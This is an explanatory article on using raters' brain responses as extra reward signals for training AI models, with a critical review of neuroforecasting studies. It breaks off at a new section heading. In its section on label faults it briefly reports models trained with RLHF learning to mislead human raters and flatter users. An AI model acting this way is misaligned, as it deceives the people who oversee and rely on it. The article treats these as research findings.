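# Neural responses as supplementary signals for rating AI model outputs

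## How do human ratings train AI models, and what could a brain response add?

A neural response is a measured change in brain activity that content evokes, such as a shift in scalp voltage when a reader meets an unexpected word, or a rise in blood oxygen in a brain region while a person watches a video. Developers already routinely use human ratings to build chatbots and image generators. People compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they chose. Researchers have proposed supplementing these ratings by recording the raters' neural responses while they read or watch the outputs. The theory is that a reader's brain registers things about an answer that their choice doesn't show.

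Since about 2010, roboticists have used scalp recordings to detect when a person notices a machine's mistake, and neuroscientists have used brain scans of small groups to forecast what much larger populations buy or watch. Similar experiments on the outputs of language and image models are small and mostly date from 2025 and 2026.

### From a click to a score

The model being trained writes two answers to the same request, and a person reads both and picks one. This choice is a preference label, which is a person's stated judgement that one model output is better than another. The label contains little information because it doesn't record how strongly the person preferred the answer, or why.

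Developers collect labels in the tens or hundreds of thousands and fit a reward model to them, a second neural network that gives any answer a single score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring output has a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73 per cent; a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. If A scores 1 higher than B and the rater chose A, the penalty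 is 0.31; if the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together.

The reward model then stands in for the raters. The main model answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. For a request x and an answer y, the usual objective is to maximise the average of

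r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability that it gave before this stage of training, and β sets the price of drifting away from the earlier model. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which the model's probability for an answer is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Turn that around and the score becomes r = β · log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the request. Two answers to the same request share that term, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a penalty that a developer can apply to the main model directly,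 for a pair in which the rater chose A:

−log σ( β · log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)] )

A reward model gives each answer an explicit score, which could be combined with a neural measurement. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no such score, so a neural measurement would have to act on the pairs of answers, by changing which answer counts as preferred or how much weight the pair gets.

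### What is left for human raters

Developers no longer rely on preference labels alone. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, they reward the model based on the result. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reports rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, with reward models used only for general requests that depend on human preference. Even for those requests, according to the later version in *Nature*, the preference pairs for helpfulness came from another DeepSeek model acting as judge rather than human raters. Anthropic has used AI feedback in this way since 2022. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) lists human feedback alongside Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. Its January 2026 announcement of a new constitution describes Claude ranking possible responses for use in training.

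People still supply signals, sometimes without thinking of themselves as raters. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The company combines rewards from several sources, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought this signal had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

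So human judgement now matters most for qualities that have no answer key, namely tone, helpfulness, taste and the look of an image, and for checking AI judges. A neural response would have to add something useful there, because software can already check things like whether a program compiles.

### What goes wrong with the labels

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) became the standard catalogue of the method's faults. Earlier and later studies have measured several of them.

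In the 2022 work on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's trained labellers agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons. If we assume for simplicity that every pair was equally hard, each rater would side with the majority about 84 per cent of the time (0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73), which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.6. On that assumption, no instrument could predict an unfamiliar rater's label more than 84 per cent of the time.

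Human ratings also reward the wrong things, including length, an assertive tone and flattery. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) trained models with a reward for length alone and reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in the settings it tested. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), participants rated responses that sided with them as higher in quality.

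Raters also cannot check some answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

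The remaining complaint is that a rater gives only one verdict, after reading a whole answer of perhaps several hundred words. If the third paragraph was excellent and the fifth was wrong, the label does not show it.

Brain recordings would help with some of these faults more than others. A brain signal of error depends on the person noticing the error, so a recording would not help when a rater cannot tell that a proof is wrong. Flattery is an even weaker reason to record brain responses, because people presumably enjoy it, and a measure of enjoyment would rise along with the rating. Recordings could help with disagreement between raters if their brain responses differ less than their opinions do. Recordings have a clear advantage on timing because they run throughout the reading.

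### What the proponents claim, and what some of them sell

In an undated blog post, *Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning*, the company Zander Labs argues that ordinary RLHF discards the "intermediary decisions, judgments, and thought processes" behind a rating. It proposes using a passive brain-computer interface, a device that estimates a person's mental state from ongoing brain activity without any effort from the wearer. The company claims four advantages: "no additional actions are required on the part of the human evaluators"; feedback arrives continuously and can attach to single words or phrases; it captures how an evaluator reached a judgement as well as the judgement itself; and it can cover several mental states at once, such as surprise and workload.

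*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) divides training feedback into explicit kinds, such as preference labels, and implicit kinds, which a system picks up without asking the person. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes scalp recordings as "a continuous, low-latency window into users' internal states" and stresses that the brain responds to errors involuntarily, so a person can give feedback without stopping the task.

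*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiment, presents the most general version of this argument. Everything a person deliberately does, including clicking, originates in brain activity, so observable actions reflect only part of that activity. A brain recording, even a blurred one, might contain parts that never show in behaviour. Donoso's candidates include hesitation, effort, confidence and the value a person places on an option.

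A brain recording can contain information that behaviour doesn't, but that information may have no bearing on whether an answer is good. Drawing on earlier work by Mineault and colleagues, Donoso says brain data would be worth having if it cost less than behavioural data or held information that behaviour cannot reveal. It does not currently cost less, and the information in recordings is hard to extract. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which is sympathetic to inferring the brain's reward functions for use in AI, concludes that comparisons between artificial networks and brain recordings cannot yet determine which objectives the brain pursues, partly because the comparison scores are noisy.

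Several advocates have a commercial stake. Zander Labs' *Aligned Machines* calls human cognition "AI's missing training modality" and offers the company's own EEG hardware, Zypher, to collect it. Co-founder Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, introduced the concept of the passive brain-computer interface. Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals* reports his belief that such devices may offer "the most concrete path to solving the AI alignment problem", though the interview also covers the risk that social networks will use unconscious reactions to manipulate people. German public money supports the hardware's development through a four-year project at the firm, with funding of 30 million euros according to the science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. Arctop, whose leadership has also proposed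 EEG as a reward for language models, sells decoding software that runs on other makers' headsets. Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne.

These claims may still be true, but each needs experimental evidence, and the experiment that the Zander Labs post offers concerns a cursor moving across a screen. The method may also save less effort than claimed, because someone still has to read the answers while wearing electrodes. Interpreting the signal requires a decoder, a statistical model that turns recorded brain activity into an estimate such as "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". Building a decoder usually involves recording people while they also report whether they are satisfied, so calibration still requires the button-pressing that the technology was supposed to eliminate.

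### Three ways to record

Most work on neural responses to AI outputs uses, or proposes to use, one of three methods. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage at the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain, which changes as active tissue draws in fresh blood. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) also tracks blood oxygen, but it shines light through the skull and measures how much returns, so it covers only the brain's outer surface. Santaniello and colleagues use fNIRS.

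| | EEG | fMRI | fNIRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Voltage at the scalp | Blood oxygen, whole brain | Blood oxygen near the surface |
| Delay | Milliseconds | Seconds | Seconds |
| Location | Coarse, mainly cortex | A few millimetres, deep regions included | A centimetre or more, outer cortex only |
| Practical burden | Cap or headset; portable, low cost | Lying still in a scanner; high cost | Cap or headband; portable, medium cost |

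The delays matter for text because an adult reads around four words a second, and the blood response measured by fMRI peaks about five seconds after its cause. By then the reader is about twenty words further on, and the responses to those words overlap. This is tolerable for rating a whole answer, and Donoso thinks fMRI could be used for that. Linking a reaction to a particular phrase requires EEG or the more expensive magnetoencephalography.

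The location of the relevant brain regions, however, favors fMRI. To measure preferences, Donoso most wants to record the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens (a small, deep region whose activity rises when people anticipate something good), and the lower parts of the prefrontal cortex. fMRI reaches these regions, but fNIRS cannot reach the striatum, and EEG gets at best a weak and ambiguous signal from it. The scientific case for a "value signal" therefore rests mostly on fMRI studies, while the practical case rests on EEG, which Donoso expects to add only marginally to the cost of a rating session but which mostly picks up other activity. Donoso hopes to close this gap by predicting fMRI activity from EEG. That may work some day, but it adds another layer of estimation between the reader's brain and the reward.

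Even a clean recording from the right brain region needs interpretation, because a region that responds to reward may also respond to novelty or salience. Donoso concedes that inferring a mental process from activity in a region is not straightforward.

### Where a neural response could enter training

One option is to make it part of the reward. Donoso's version takes the RLHF objective and adds a term:

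r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

B is a number derived from activity in a brain region involved in valuation, and α sets how much it counts. If α is zero, this is ordinary RLHF. Training generates far more answers than anyone will ever read in a scanner, so in practice B would have to come from another model that predicts brain responses to answers no one has seen. A milder variant keeps the reward model but trains it to predict both ratings and brain responses, which might make its scores more robust. Researchers can also feed EEG into a reward model alongside the text. This works for an experiment, but it's unclear what would replace the EEG input when no one is wearing a headset.

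A more modest use keeps the rater's label and uses the recording only to adjust the label's weight. If a rater chose A but the signals suggested low confidence, the developer might count that label at half strength or send the pair to someone else. This is easier for the decoder, which only has to spot doubtful labels. But developers can also look for doubtful labels more cheaply, by asking raters how sure they are or timing their clicks.

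In the last use, the raters serve as a sample of the public. The developer averages a small group's brain responses to each output and uses the average to forecast how a wider audience will react. Here it hardly matters whether the recording matches what any one participant said.

### What would count as evidence

Each use needs its own test, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another.

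The easiest test is to predict a person's rating from that person's EEG recording. A decoder that does no better than chance is probably a poor substitute for labels. But passing the test shows only that the recording and the rating share some information. Even perfect predictions would only duplicate, at greater expense, ratings the developer already has.

A neural response is useful as a supplement to ratings to the extent that it improves prediction beyond what self-report achieves alone. This improvement is called incremental value, and self-report means whatever people say about their own response by rating, choice or questionnaire. To measure incremental value, a researcher fits one model on self-report alone and another on self-report plus the neural response, then compares them on data that neither has seen. If the first predicts some outcome correctly 70 per cent of the time and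 the second 72 per cent, the incremental value is two percentage points. Choosing the outcome is difficult because it has to be something the rating gets wrong or leaves open, such as the same person's view a week later, an expert's check of the facts, or what other people choose. The rating itself can't be the outcome, since self-report already predicts it perfectly.

EEG can also be compared with an existing reward model instead of the rater's own report. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* is a dataset of recordings from 21 people as they judged pairs of answers from models that handle both images and text. The EEG carried information about their preferences, but adding it to pretrained reward models did not improve on the reward models alone. In an important control, real EEG consistently outperformed artificial noise used in its place.

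Earlier studies that trained models on brain data reported modest gains, but some of those gains may not depend on what the brain data contains. Extra training targets of almost any kind can keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow, 2026) presents a theory in which even brain data unrelated to the task can help a little. An improvement over a model trained without EEG is therefore weak evidence that the brain contributed anything. The model trained with EEG also has to outperform one trained with noise of similar structure.

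The same paper proposes a different currency for the benefit, which is how many extra task labels the brain data replaces. Write ε(n_B, n_T) for the error of a model trained on n_B brain recordings and n_T labels. The exchange rate ρ is the number that satisfies

ε(n_B, n_T) = ε(0, n_T + ρ · n_B)

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels and 2,000 recordings, and each recording turns out to be worth half a label (ρ = 0.5). The recordings then replace 1,000 of the 11,000 labels the developer would otherwise have needed, or 9 per cent. If a recording costs more than half as much as a label, buying the extra 1,000 labels would have been cheaper.

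Lewis and colleagues derive ρ for a simplified setting in which tasks and brain responses are both linear functions of the input, with Gaussian noise, and recordings exist only during training. The last condition fits chatbots well, but the assumption of linearity does not. The rate ρ improves when labels are noisy relative to brain data and when the recorded brain features align with the features that matter for the task. It falls as recordings accumulate. Unless the alignment is perfect, the total value of the recordings levels off at a fixed number of labels, so the percentage of labels saved shrinks towards zero as the number of labels grows. Brain recordings therefore suit small, hard-to-label problems much better than general chatbot training, where labels are plentiful.

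According to the paper, when data is plentiful, recordings help only by teaching a model to ignore features that the measured brain activity doesn't respond to. They add nothing about the features it does respond to. The paper doesn't apply this to ratings, but if the same held there, a recording would be useful mainly for showing which properties of an answer readers don't respond to. Length might be one, if raters reward it without otherwise reacting to it, though nobody has shown that they do.

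Predicting a population's response requires a different design, in which the unit of analysis is the output rather than the person. A researcher averages a small group's responses to each of many items and tests whether those averages predict an outcome measured outside the group, such as sales, views or the choices of thousands of strangers. The fair comparison is with the same group's average self-report on the same items. A brain signal that fails to predict individual ratings could still predict the population outcome if each person's rating mixed a shared reaction with individual quirks and the signal mainly followed the shared part. Neuroforecasting, the use of a small group's brain activity to predict the aggregate choices of a much larger one, rests on the hypothesis that some brain responses behave this way.

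## Can the brain activity of a few dozen people predict what a population chooses?

Neuroforecasting developed in advertising and entertainment, where public records show how many people called a helpline, bought a song or backed a film. Its best-known studies scanned roughly 30 to 40 people each. Several found that activity in one or two brain regions tracked the public's response when the participants' own ratings and choices did not. An AI developer would want brain data to add this kind of information to ratings. But each study used few items, and the self-reports used for comparison were often nearly useless as predictors.

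### How the forecast works

Researchers show every participant the same items in an fMRI scanner and measure how much the signal changes in a region they picked beforehand. They average those changes, and the participants' ratings or choices, for each item. The last step is a regression across items:

Y_j = a + b · S_j + c · N_j + e_j

Here Y_j is what the public did with item j, S_j is the group's average self-report, N_j is the group's average neural response, and e_j is the part of Y_j that the other terms don't explain. The incremental value is how much adding N_j improves the fit.

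Researchers usually report the fit as R², the share of the variation between items that the equation accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Adding a predictor never lowers R², even if the predictor is random, so many researchers also report the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes each extra predictor. A lower AIC is better.

The equation has one row per item, so a study of 30 people and three advertisements has three data points. Scanning more people makes each N_j less noisy but doesn't add rows.

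Picking the region beforehand matters because a scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, and searching them all for a match with 36 outcomes would turn up some by chance. Brian Knutson's group at Stanford, which ran several of the studies below, measures activity in small spheres in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, at coordinates taken from earlier work.

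### From a helpline to a film market

Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012), in *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior*, scanned about thirty smokers while they watched television advertisements from three campaigns for a quitting helpline. Ranking the campaigns by activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex gave the same order as ranking them by the change in calls after each one aired. The smokers' own predictions gave a different order. With only three campaigns, however, a random order would match one time in six, and there are too few data points to estimate how much the brain data adds to the smokers' predictions.

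In the same year, Berns and Moore published *A Neural Predictor of Cultural Popularity*, for which adolescents listened to songs by little-known artists in the scanner. How much the listeners liked a song did not predict its sales. But according to *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, the songs' popularity over the next three years correlated with activity in and around the nucleus accumbens and in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex.

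Neither study compared the participants' choices with the public's choices about the same thing. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson made that comparison in *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), using 36 documentary projects that had just appeared on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, before anyone knew which would reach their funding targets. Thirty people saw each project's picture for two seconds and its description for six, then had four seconds to say whether they would fund it. Each person had $5 of real money, and one of their decisions, drawn at random, would count. Weeks later, 18 of the 36 projects had reached their targets.

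Adding brain data to the participants' ratings did not improve predictions of their own choices. A classifier that used only the ratings predicted 86.4 per cent of held-out choices correctly, while one that used only activity in the chosen brain regions predicted 57.8 per cent. A classifier that used both predicted 85.7 per cent.

In the Kickstarter study, by contrast, projects that the participants liked more did slightly worse with the public (a correlation of −0.23), as did projects that more of them chose to fund (−0.15), though neither correlation differs reliably from zero. Activity in the nucleus accumbens was higher for projects that later succeeded (p = 0.029). Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped to predict individual choices but not the market outcome. The AIC, for which lower is better, was 52.1 for the model with brain regions, 54.6 for the one with ratings and choices,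 and 59.1 for a model that combined them all. On held-out data, self-report classified the outcomes with 52.9 per cent accuracy, the brain regions with 59.1 per cent, and a whole-brain model with 67 per cent.

Those accuracies are less impressive when converted to numbers of projects. An accuracy of 59.1 per cent on 36 projects is about 21 correct predictions, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. Genevsky and colleagues describe the held-out fifth of the data as trials in their methods and as projects in their results. Their reported p-value of 0.008 is presumably so low because it comes from counting trials, in which the same 36 outcomes recur for each participant. The whole-brain accuracy corresponds to 24 projects, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in thirty, but the researchers also chose how much of the brain image to keep by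 picking the setting that gave the highest accuracy.

The type of picture also predicted success, and was much cheaper to use than brain activity. Of the projects whose picture showed a face, 83 per cent succeeded, against 50 per cent of those with text and 17 per cent of those with a place. Each type made up a third of the set. Someone who guessed success for every face, failure for every place and tossed a coin for the rest would expect to get 26 of the 36 right, or 72 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because this rule was chosen with the results already known, and the authors report that controlling for picture type did not change their results. Still, a reward model for images would already have the picture, so a fair test of what brain data adds to AI training would have to include what software can learn from the picture.

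Genevsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 people and another 36 projects. Activity in the nucleus accumbens again separated successes from failures, although its p-value rose to between 0.05 and 0.10 when the regression also included every other measure. Accuracy was 61.1 per cent for the brain regions and 55.8 per cent for self-report. But 22 of these projects failed, so a forecaster who predicted failure every time would also have scored 61.1 per cent. The researchers used a benchmark of 50 per cent, which suits the evenly split first study but not this one, so the regression is better evidence than the accuracy score that the effect recurred.

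In *Brain Activity Forecasts Video Engagement in an Internet Attention Market* (2020), Tong and colleagues scanned 40 people as they watched 32 YouTube clips from science and nature channels, each one to three minutes long. Participants had to watch the first few seconds and could then skip the rest. Higher activity in the nucleus accumbens at the start of a clip was associated with more views and longer viewing on YouTube. Higher activity in the anterior insula, a region that responds when people anticipate something bad, was associated with fewer views and shorter viewing. These brain measures improved on forecasts from conventional measures. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex again predicted individual choices but not the public's.

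Researchers have since applied the method to many other things. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* lists microloan appeals and news summaries as earlier examples, then applies the method to share prices. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* reports forecasts of investor interest from the EEG of 28 viewers.

### Why would brain activity generalise better than choice?

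Surprisingly, brain activity on the way to a choice can predict what strangers will choose better than the choice itself does. Knutson's group explains this with a sequence they call affect, integration and motivation. An item first sets off a quick good or bad feeling, which they link to the nucleus accumbens and the anterior insula. The person then weighs that feeling against memories, circumstances and plans, and the medial prefrontal cortex becomes more active. This leads to an urge to act, and finally to a button press. The timing in the 2017 scans fits this order. Early in the eight-second presentation, activity in the nucleus accumbens distinguished the projects that people would fund from those they would not. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex did so only later.

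Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, combine this sequence with a standard economic model in which the value of an option has more than one source:

U_io = V_ao + V_io

U_io is the total value, or utility, of option o to individual i. In this model, V_ao is the part that everyone shares and corresponds to the early feeling, while V_io is the part specific to that individual and corresponds to the later weighing-up. Most viewers may warm to a film project that opens with a photograph of a laughing fisherman, but one remembers that she is short of money and another has seen enough films about the sea, so both decline. Their reasons don't help a forecaster predict what the next viewer will do. If the nucleus accumbens mostly follows V_ao, its activity leaves those reasons out.

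In the model, a small group's choices can mislead in two ways. With too few people, the personal parts may not cancel, which adds noise. The group may also share tastes that the public lacks, as a sample of students might, which adds bias. Adding more people from the same pool would reduce the noise but not the bias.

Noise is a weak explanation for samples of 30. Let σ² be the variance of the shared value across items and τ² the variance of the personal part. If the personal parts are independent, and choices reveal utility directly, the average over n people has a squared correlation with the shared value of

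σ² / (σ² + τ²/n)

If the personal part of people's choices has nine times the variance of the shared part, one person's choices share only 10 per cent of their variance with the common value, but the average of 32 people shares 78 per cent. The personal variance would have to be nearly 300 times the shared variance to bring that average down to 10 per cent. So if the choices of 32 people barely predict what the public chooses, it is more likely that those people did not represent the public or that they answered a different question.

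### The test on matched and unmatched audiences

The 2025 experiments examined the first of those reasons, the wrong people. Genevsky and colleagues reused existing scans. The 33 people in the video experiment came from the YouTube study. The 32 in the crowdfunding experiment appear to be the sample from the second Kickstarter study, with the same number of women and the same average age. The new data came from two online groups. In one, 2,956 people saw the 36 film projects in random pairs and picked the one they preferred from each pair. In the other, 992 people watched the first 15 seconds of each of the 32 videos and said whether they would keep watching. The outcome was the number of times people chose each item.

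The researchers then ranked the online participants by how closely they resembled the people in the scanner in age, gender, education, socioeconomic status, marital status and employment. They measured resemblance with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between these traits, so being both older and married doesn't count as two separate differences. They split the ranking into quarters and tried to forecast each quarter's choices. The table gives R² for the whole audience and for the most and least similar quarters.

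| Audience | Laboratory choices alone | Brain activity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film projects, all 2,956 people | 0.099 | 0.252 | 0.311 |
| Film projects, closest quarter | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.356 |
| Film projects, most distant quarter | 0.076 | 0.231 | 0.273 |
| Videos, all 992 people | 0.005 | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| Videos, closest quarter | 0.004 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Videos, most distant quarter | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.272 |

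For the full audiences, adding brain activity to laboratory choices raised R² by 0.21 for the film projects and 0.22 for the videos. Part of each gain is an artefact of adding two predictors, one per brain region, because two columns of random numbers would have raised R² by about 0.05 and 0.07 on average. The observed gains are three or four times as large, and a standard F-test on the published values gives p-values of about 0.014 and 0.029. Nearly all of the gain comes from the nucleus accumbens, since the coefficients imply that this region alone would raise R² by about 0.22 and 0.19.

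The video result is somewhat weaker than it appears in the paper's text. The t-value for the nucleus accumbens is 4.09 in the text, but 2.8 when calculated from the coefficient and standard error in the accompanying table (0.512 and 0.181). The result is still significant at the 1 per cent level.

The results for the film projects and the closest quarter are the most relevant to a developer, because laboratory choices alone accounted for 19 per cent of the variation there, and adding brain activity raised the figure to 36 per cent. Most other comparisons in the field compare a brain signal with self-report that had already failed. Here the signal improved on a useful baseline, which it would also need to do with the preference labels of carefully chosen raters.

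Across the experiments, the laboratory choices lost predictive power as the audience grew less like the people in the scanner (p = 0.012), but the predictive power of nucleus accumbens activity did not decline significantly (p = 0.558). Genevsky and colleagues also resampled their data 10,000 times. In about 97 per cent of the resamples, moving to the least similar audience reduced the predictive power of the choices more than that of the brain signal. However, they compared each resample with the median change in the brain signal, which ignores the uncertainty in that change, so the true figure is probably lower.

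The authors describe the same pattern for the videos, but the table gives it less support. Laboratory choices had almost no predictive power for the videos even in the closest quarter, where R² was 0.004, so it could not fall much for less similar audiences. In the most distant quarter, the relation was, if anything, negative. Only the film projects show choices predicting outcomes for similar people and becoming less predictive for dissimilar ones.

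Differences between the tasks may explain why the video choices failed among people of similar background. People in the scanner could skip a clip at any point after the first few seconds, while people online saw 15 seconds and then answered yes or no. For the film projects, the scanner group decided about each one separately and with money at stake, while the online group picked from pairs. The large online samples' own choices were little better as predictors, correlating at only 0.12 with the earlier outcomes on Kickstarter and 0.24 with those on YouTube. Neither correlation was significant. Nearly 3,000 people are enough to average out personal quirks, so something about the question, the people or the date must have differed, as the authors suggest.

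Genevsky and colleagues argue that the comparison was fair because choices and brain activity both had to forecast the same online task. But a mismatch between the lab and online tasks could hurt the forecasts from choices more. The brain measurement covers only about the first four seconds of each item, when people in both settings were looking at the same picture or opening shots. The choice came later and depended on the terms of the task. This fits their theory that the final action depends on context more than any earlier step does. It also suggests that matching the questions could be a cheaper remedy than brain scanning. Brain activity might lose much of its advantage if researchers asked the people in the scanner the same question that they later put to the public, and AI developers can usually arrange that because they write the instructions for their raters.

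The researchers also examined the theory's central assumption, that people share the early response more than the later one. They measured how consistently the items affected different people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency in the nucleus accumbens was 0.44 in the crowdfunding experiment and 0.41 in the video experiment, both significant. In the medial prefrontal cortex it was 0.27 and 0.20, neither significant. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the researchers did not report testing it. The analysis also covered only these two regions, while the theory most needs a comparison with people's choices. The accompanying statistics imply that the figures describe the group's average, so one person's scan would carry far less of the shared signal.

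### How many people does a forecast need?

Scanning is expensive, so Genevsky and colleagues tested how few participants a forecast needs. They drew 1,000 random samples of their participants at each size, from one person to the full group, and refitted the forecast each time. In the crowdfunding experiment, the typical p-value for the nucleus accumbens fell below 0.05 at 14 people and stayed below it in larger samples. The video experiment required 23 people. Forecasts based on participants' laboratory choices did not reach significance at any sample size. The researchers conclude that 20 to 25 people seemed sufficient in these two markets, but leave open whether that holds elsewhere.

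These thresholds are probably optimistic for a new study. The samples all came from the 32 or 33 people whose full data had already given a significant result, and every redraw used the same items. The procedure therefore shows how many of these participants it takes to recover a known finding. A researcher testing new items, with an effect of unknown size, would want more participants than that. A p-value below 0.05 also doesn't make a forecast accurate. Even with everyone included, brain activity explained only about a quarter of the variation between items.

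The number of items is harder to increase. Each film project took about 16 seconds in the scanner, so 36 of them filled roughly ten minutes. A few hundred short items might fit into a long session, but answers from a chatbot can take a minute or more to read.

### What happens when the datasets are pooled?

Christin Scholz, Hang-Yee Chan and colleagues studied a much larger set of items in *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (November 2025). They combined the raw data from 16 fMRI studies, with 572 participants, 739 messages and 21,688 trials, and analysed it all in the same way. The messages included health campaigns, crowdfunding appeals and commercial advertisements, as text, images or video. For each message, they had the scanned participants' reactions and a measure of its success with a large audience, such as click-through rates, donations or views.

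They looked first at two systems: the reward system, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and the mentalising system, which is active when people think about themselves or about what others are thinking. Activity linked to both systems was associated with a message's effectiveness, both among the participants and at scale. It also contained information about success at scale that the participants' self-reports lacked.

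The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.22 at the population level, the researchers told Dolan (2026) in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*. Cohen's d expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. If one sorted messages into successful and unsuccessful halves and drew one from each, at a d of 0.22 the successful message would have the higher brain response about 56 per cent of the time. This effect corresponds to roughly 1 per cent of the variance, compared with gains of more than 20 per cent in the 2025 experiments. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because results from single trials contain noise that averaging over a group removes. Studies with few items also tend to overestimate effects, because only large estimates reach significance in them. For a new kind of content, it is safer to expect an effect closer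 to the pooled figure.

The pooled data also complicate the account in which feelings are shared and deliberation is private. According to Dolan, activity in the mentalising system predicted success with large audiences after the researchers controlled for self-report. That system includes the medial prefrontal cortex, which Knutson's group associates with idiosyncratic considerations. Activity there did not forecast either of the markets they studied, but the smokers' helpline study had also implicated this region.

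Genevsky and colleagues offer a possible answer, which they call market matching. The brain region that is useful for prediction may depend on the decision, with the nucleus accumbens suited to things people want, the anterior insula to things they want to avoid (insurance, for instance), and the medial prefrontal cortex to social or long-term matters. This is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers name the region before they see the outcomes. It also leaves a developer unsure which region to measure, since a funny image and a careful answer about a mortgage might call for different ones. None of these studies scanned people while they compared chatbots' answers.

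In an exploratory whole-brain search, activity related to emotion tracked a message's success with large audiences more than its effect on the people in the scanner. If that holds up, such activity could help forecast the public's response but be of little use for predicting the raters' own labels. However, the researchers had not predicted this result, and the direction of the relationship may vary. In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, smokers in a scanner viewed web banners from a real campaign. The more closely their brain responses resembled a known pattern for negative emotion, the fewer people clicked on the banner online.

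Effects also differed between kinds of message, and researchers can't yet explain why. Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* attributes this gap in understanding partly to how rarely persuasion researchers work across fields. The original studies also used different scanners and tasks, and most of their participants came from Western, educated and rich societies. For now, a developer can't assume the signal will be as strong in one domain as in another.

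### Will it work on new items and in other hands?

The pooled analysis is less independent of the earlier work than its size suggests, because all 16 datasets came from its co-authors, who include Genevsky, Knutson, Falk and Lieberman. Reanalyzing the data in a uniform way removes the worry that each team picked the method that gave the best results on its own data, but it cannot show what laboratories with no stake in the idea would find. Most of the evidence that nucleus accumbens activity in particular predicts a population's choices better than participants' own choices do comes from Knutson's group. The 2025 experiments added new audiences but no new brain scans.

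*From metric to model* (Ramsøy, 2026) compares this with the replication record of psychology as a whole. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published experiments, only about 36 per cent of the replications reached statistical significance, and the average effect was about half the original size. Ramsøy warns that a single small study of a brain measure is a weak basis for an AI system, because a model will learn a spurious pattern as readily as a real one. He works at Neurons, a company that predicts consumers' responses, so he is unlikely to be hostile to this research. The most informative study now would come from an independent laboratory that published its choice of brain region, items and analysis plan before scanning anyone.

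He also points out that neuroforecasting studies relate a group's average response to outcomes within one set of items, which is different from forecasting the outcome of a new item. The R² values in the 2025 experiments come from the same 36 projects and 32 videos used to fit the equations. The 2017 study tested its predictions on held-out data, with modest accuracy. A practical forecaster would have to fit the equation to old items, then apply it with the same coefficients to new items whose outcomes are still unknown.

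Even then, people would have to lie in a scanner for every new item. An advertising agency with four versions of a film, or a developer with a few candidate styles for a chatbot, might accept that. Training an AI model would instead have to rely on a second model that predicts brain responses. Ramsøy describes companies already trying to build such models for advertisements. The second model's errors would add to those of the forecast, and the pooled forecast is already weak.

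## Does EEG reveal anything that ratings miss?

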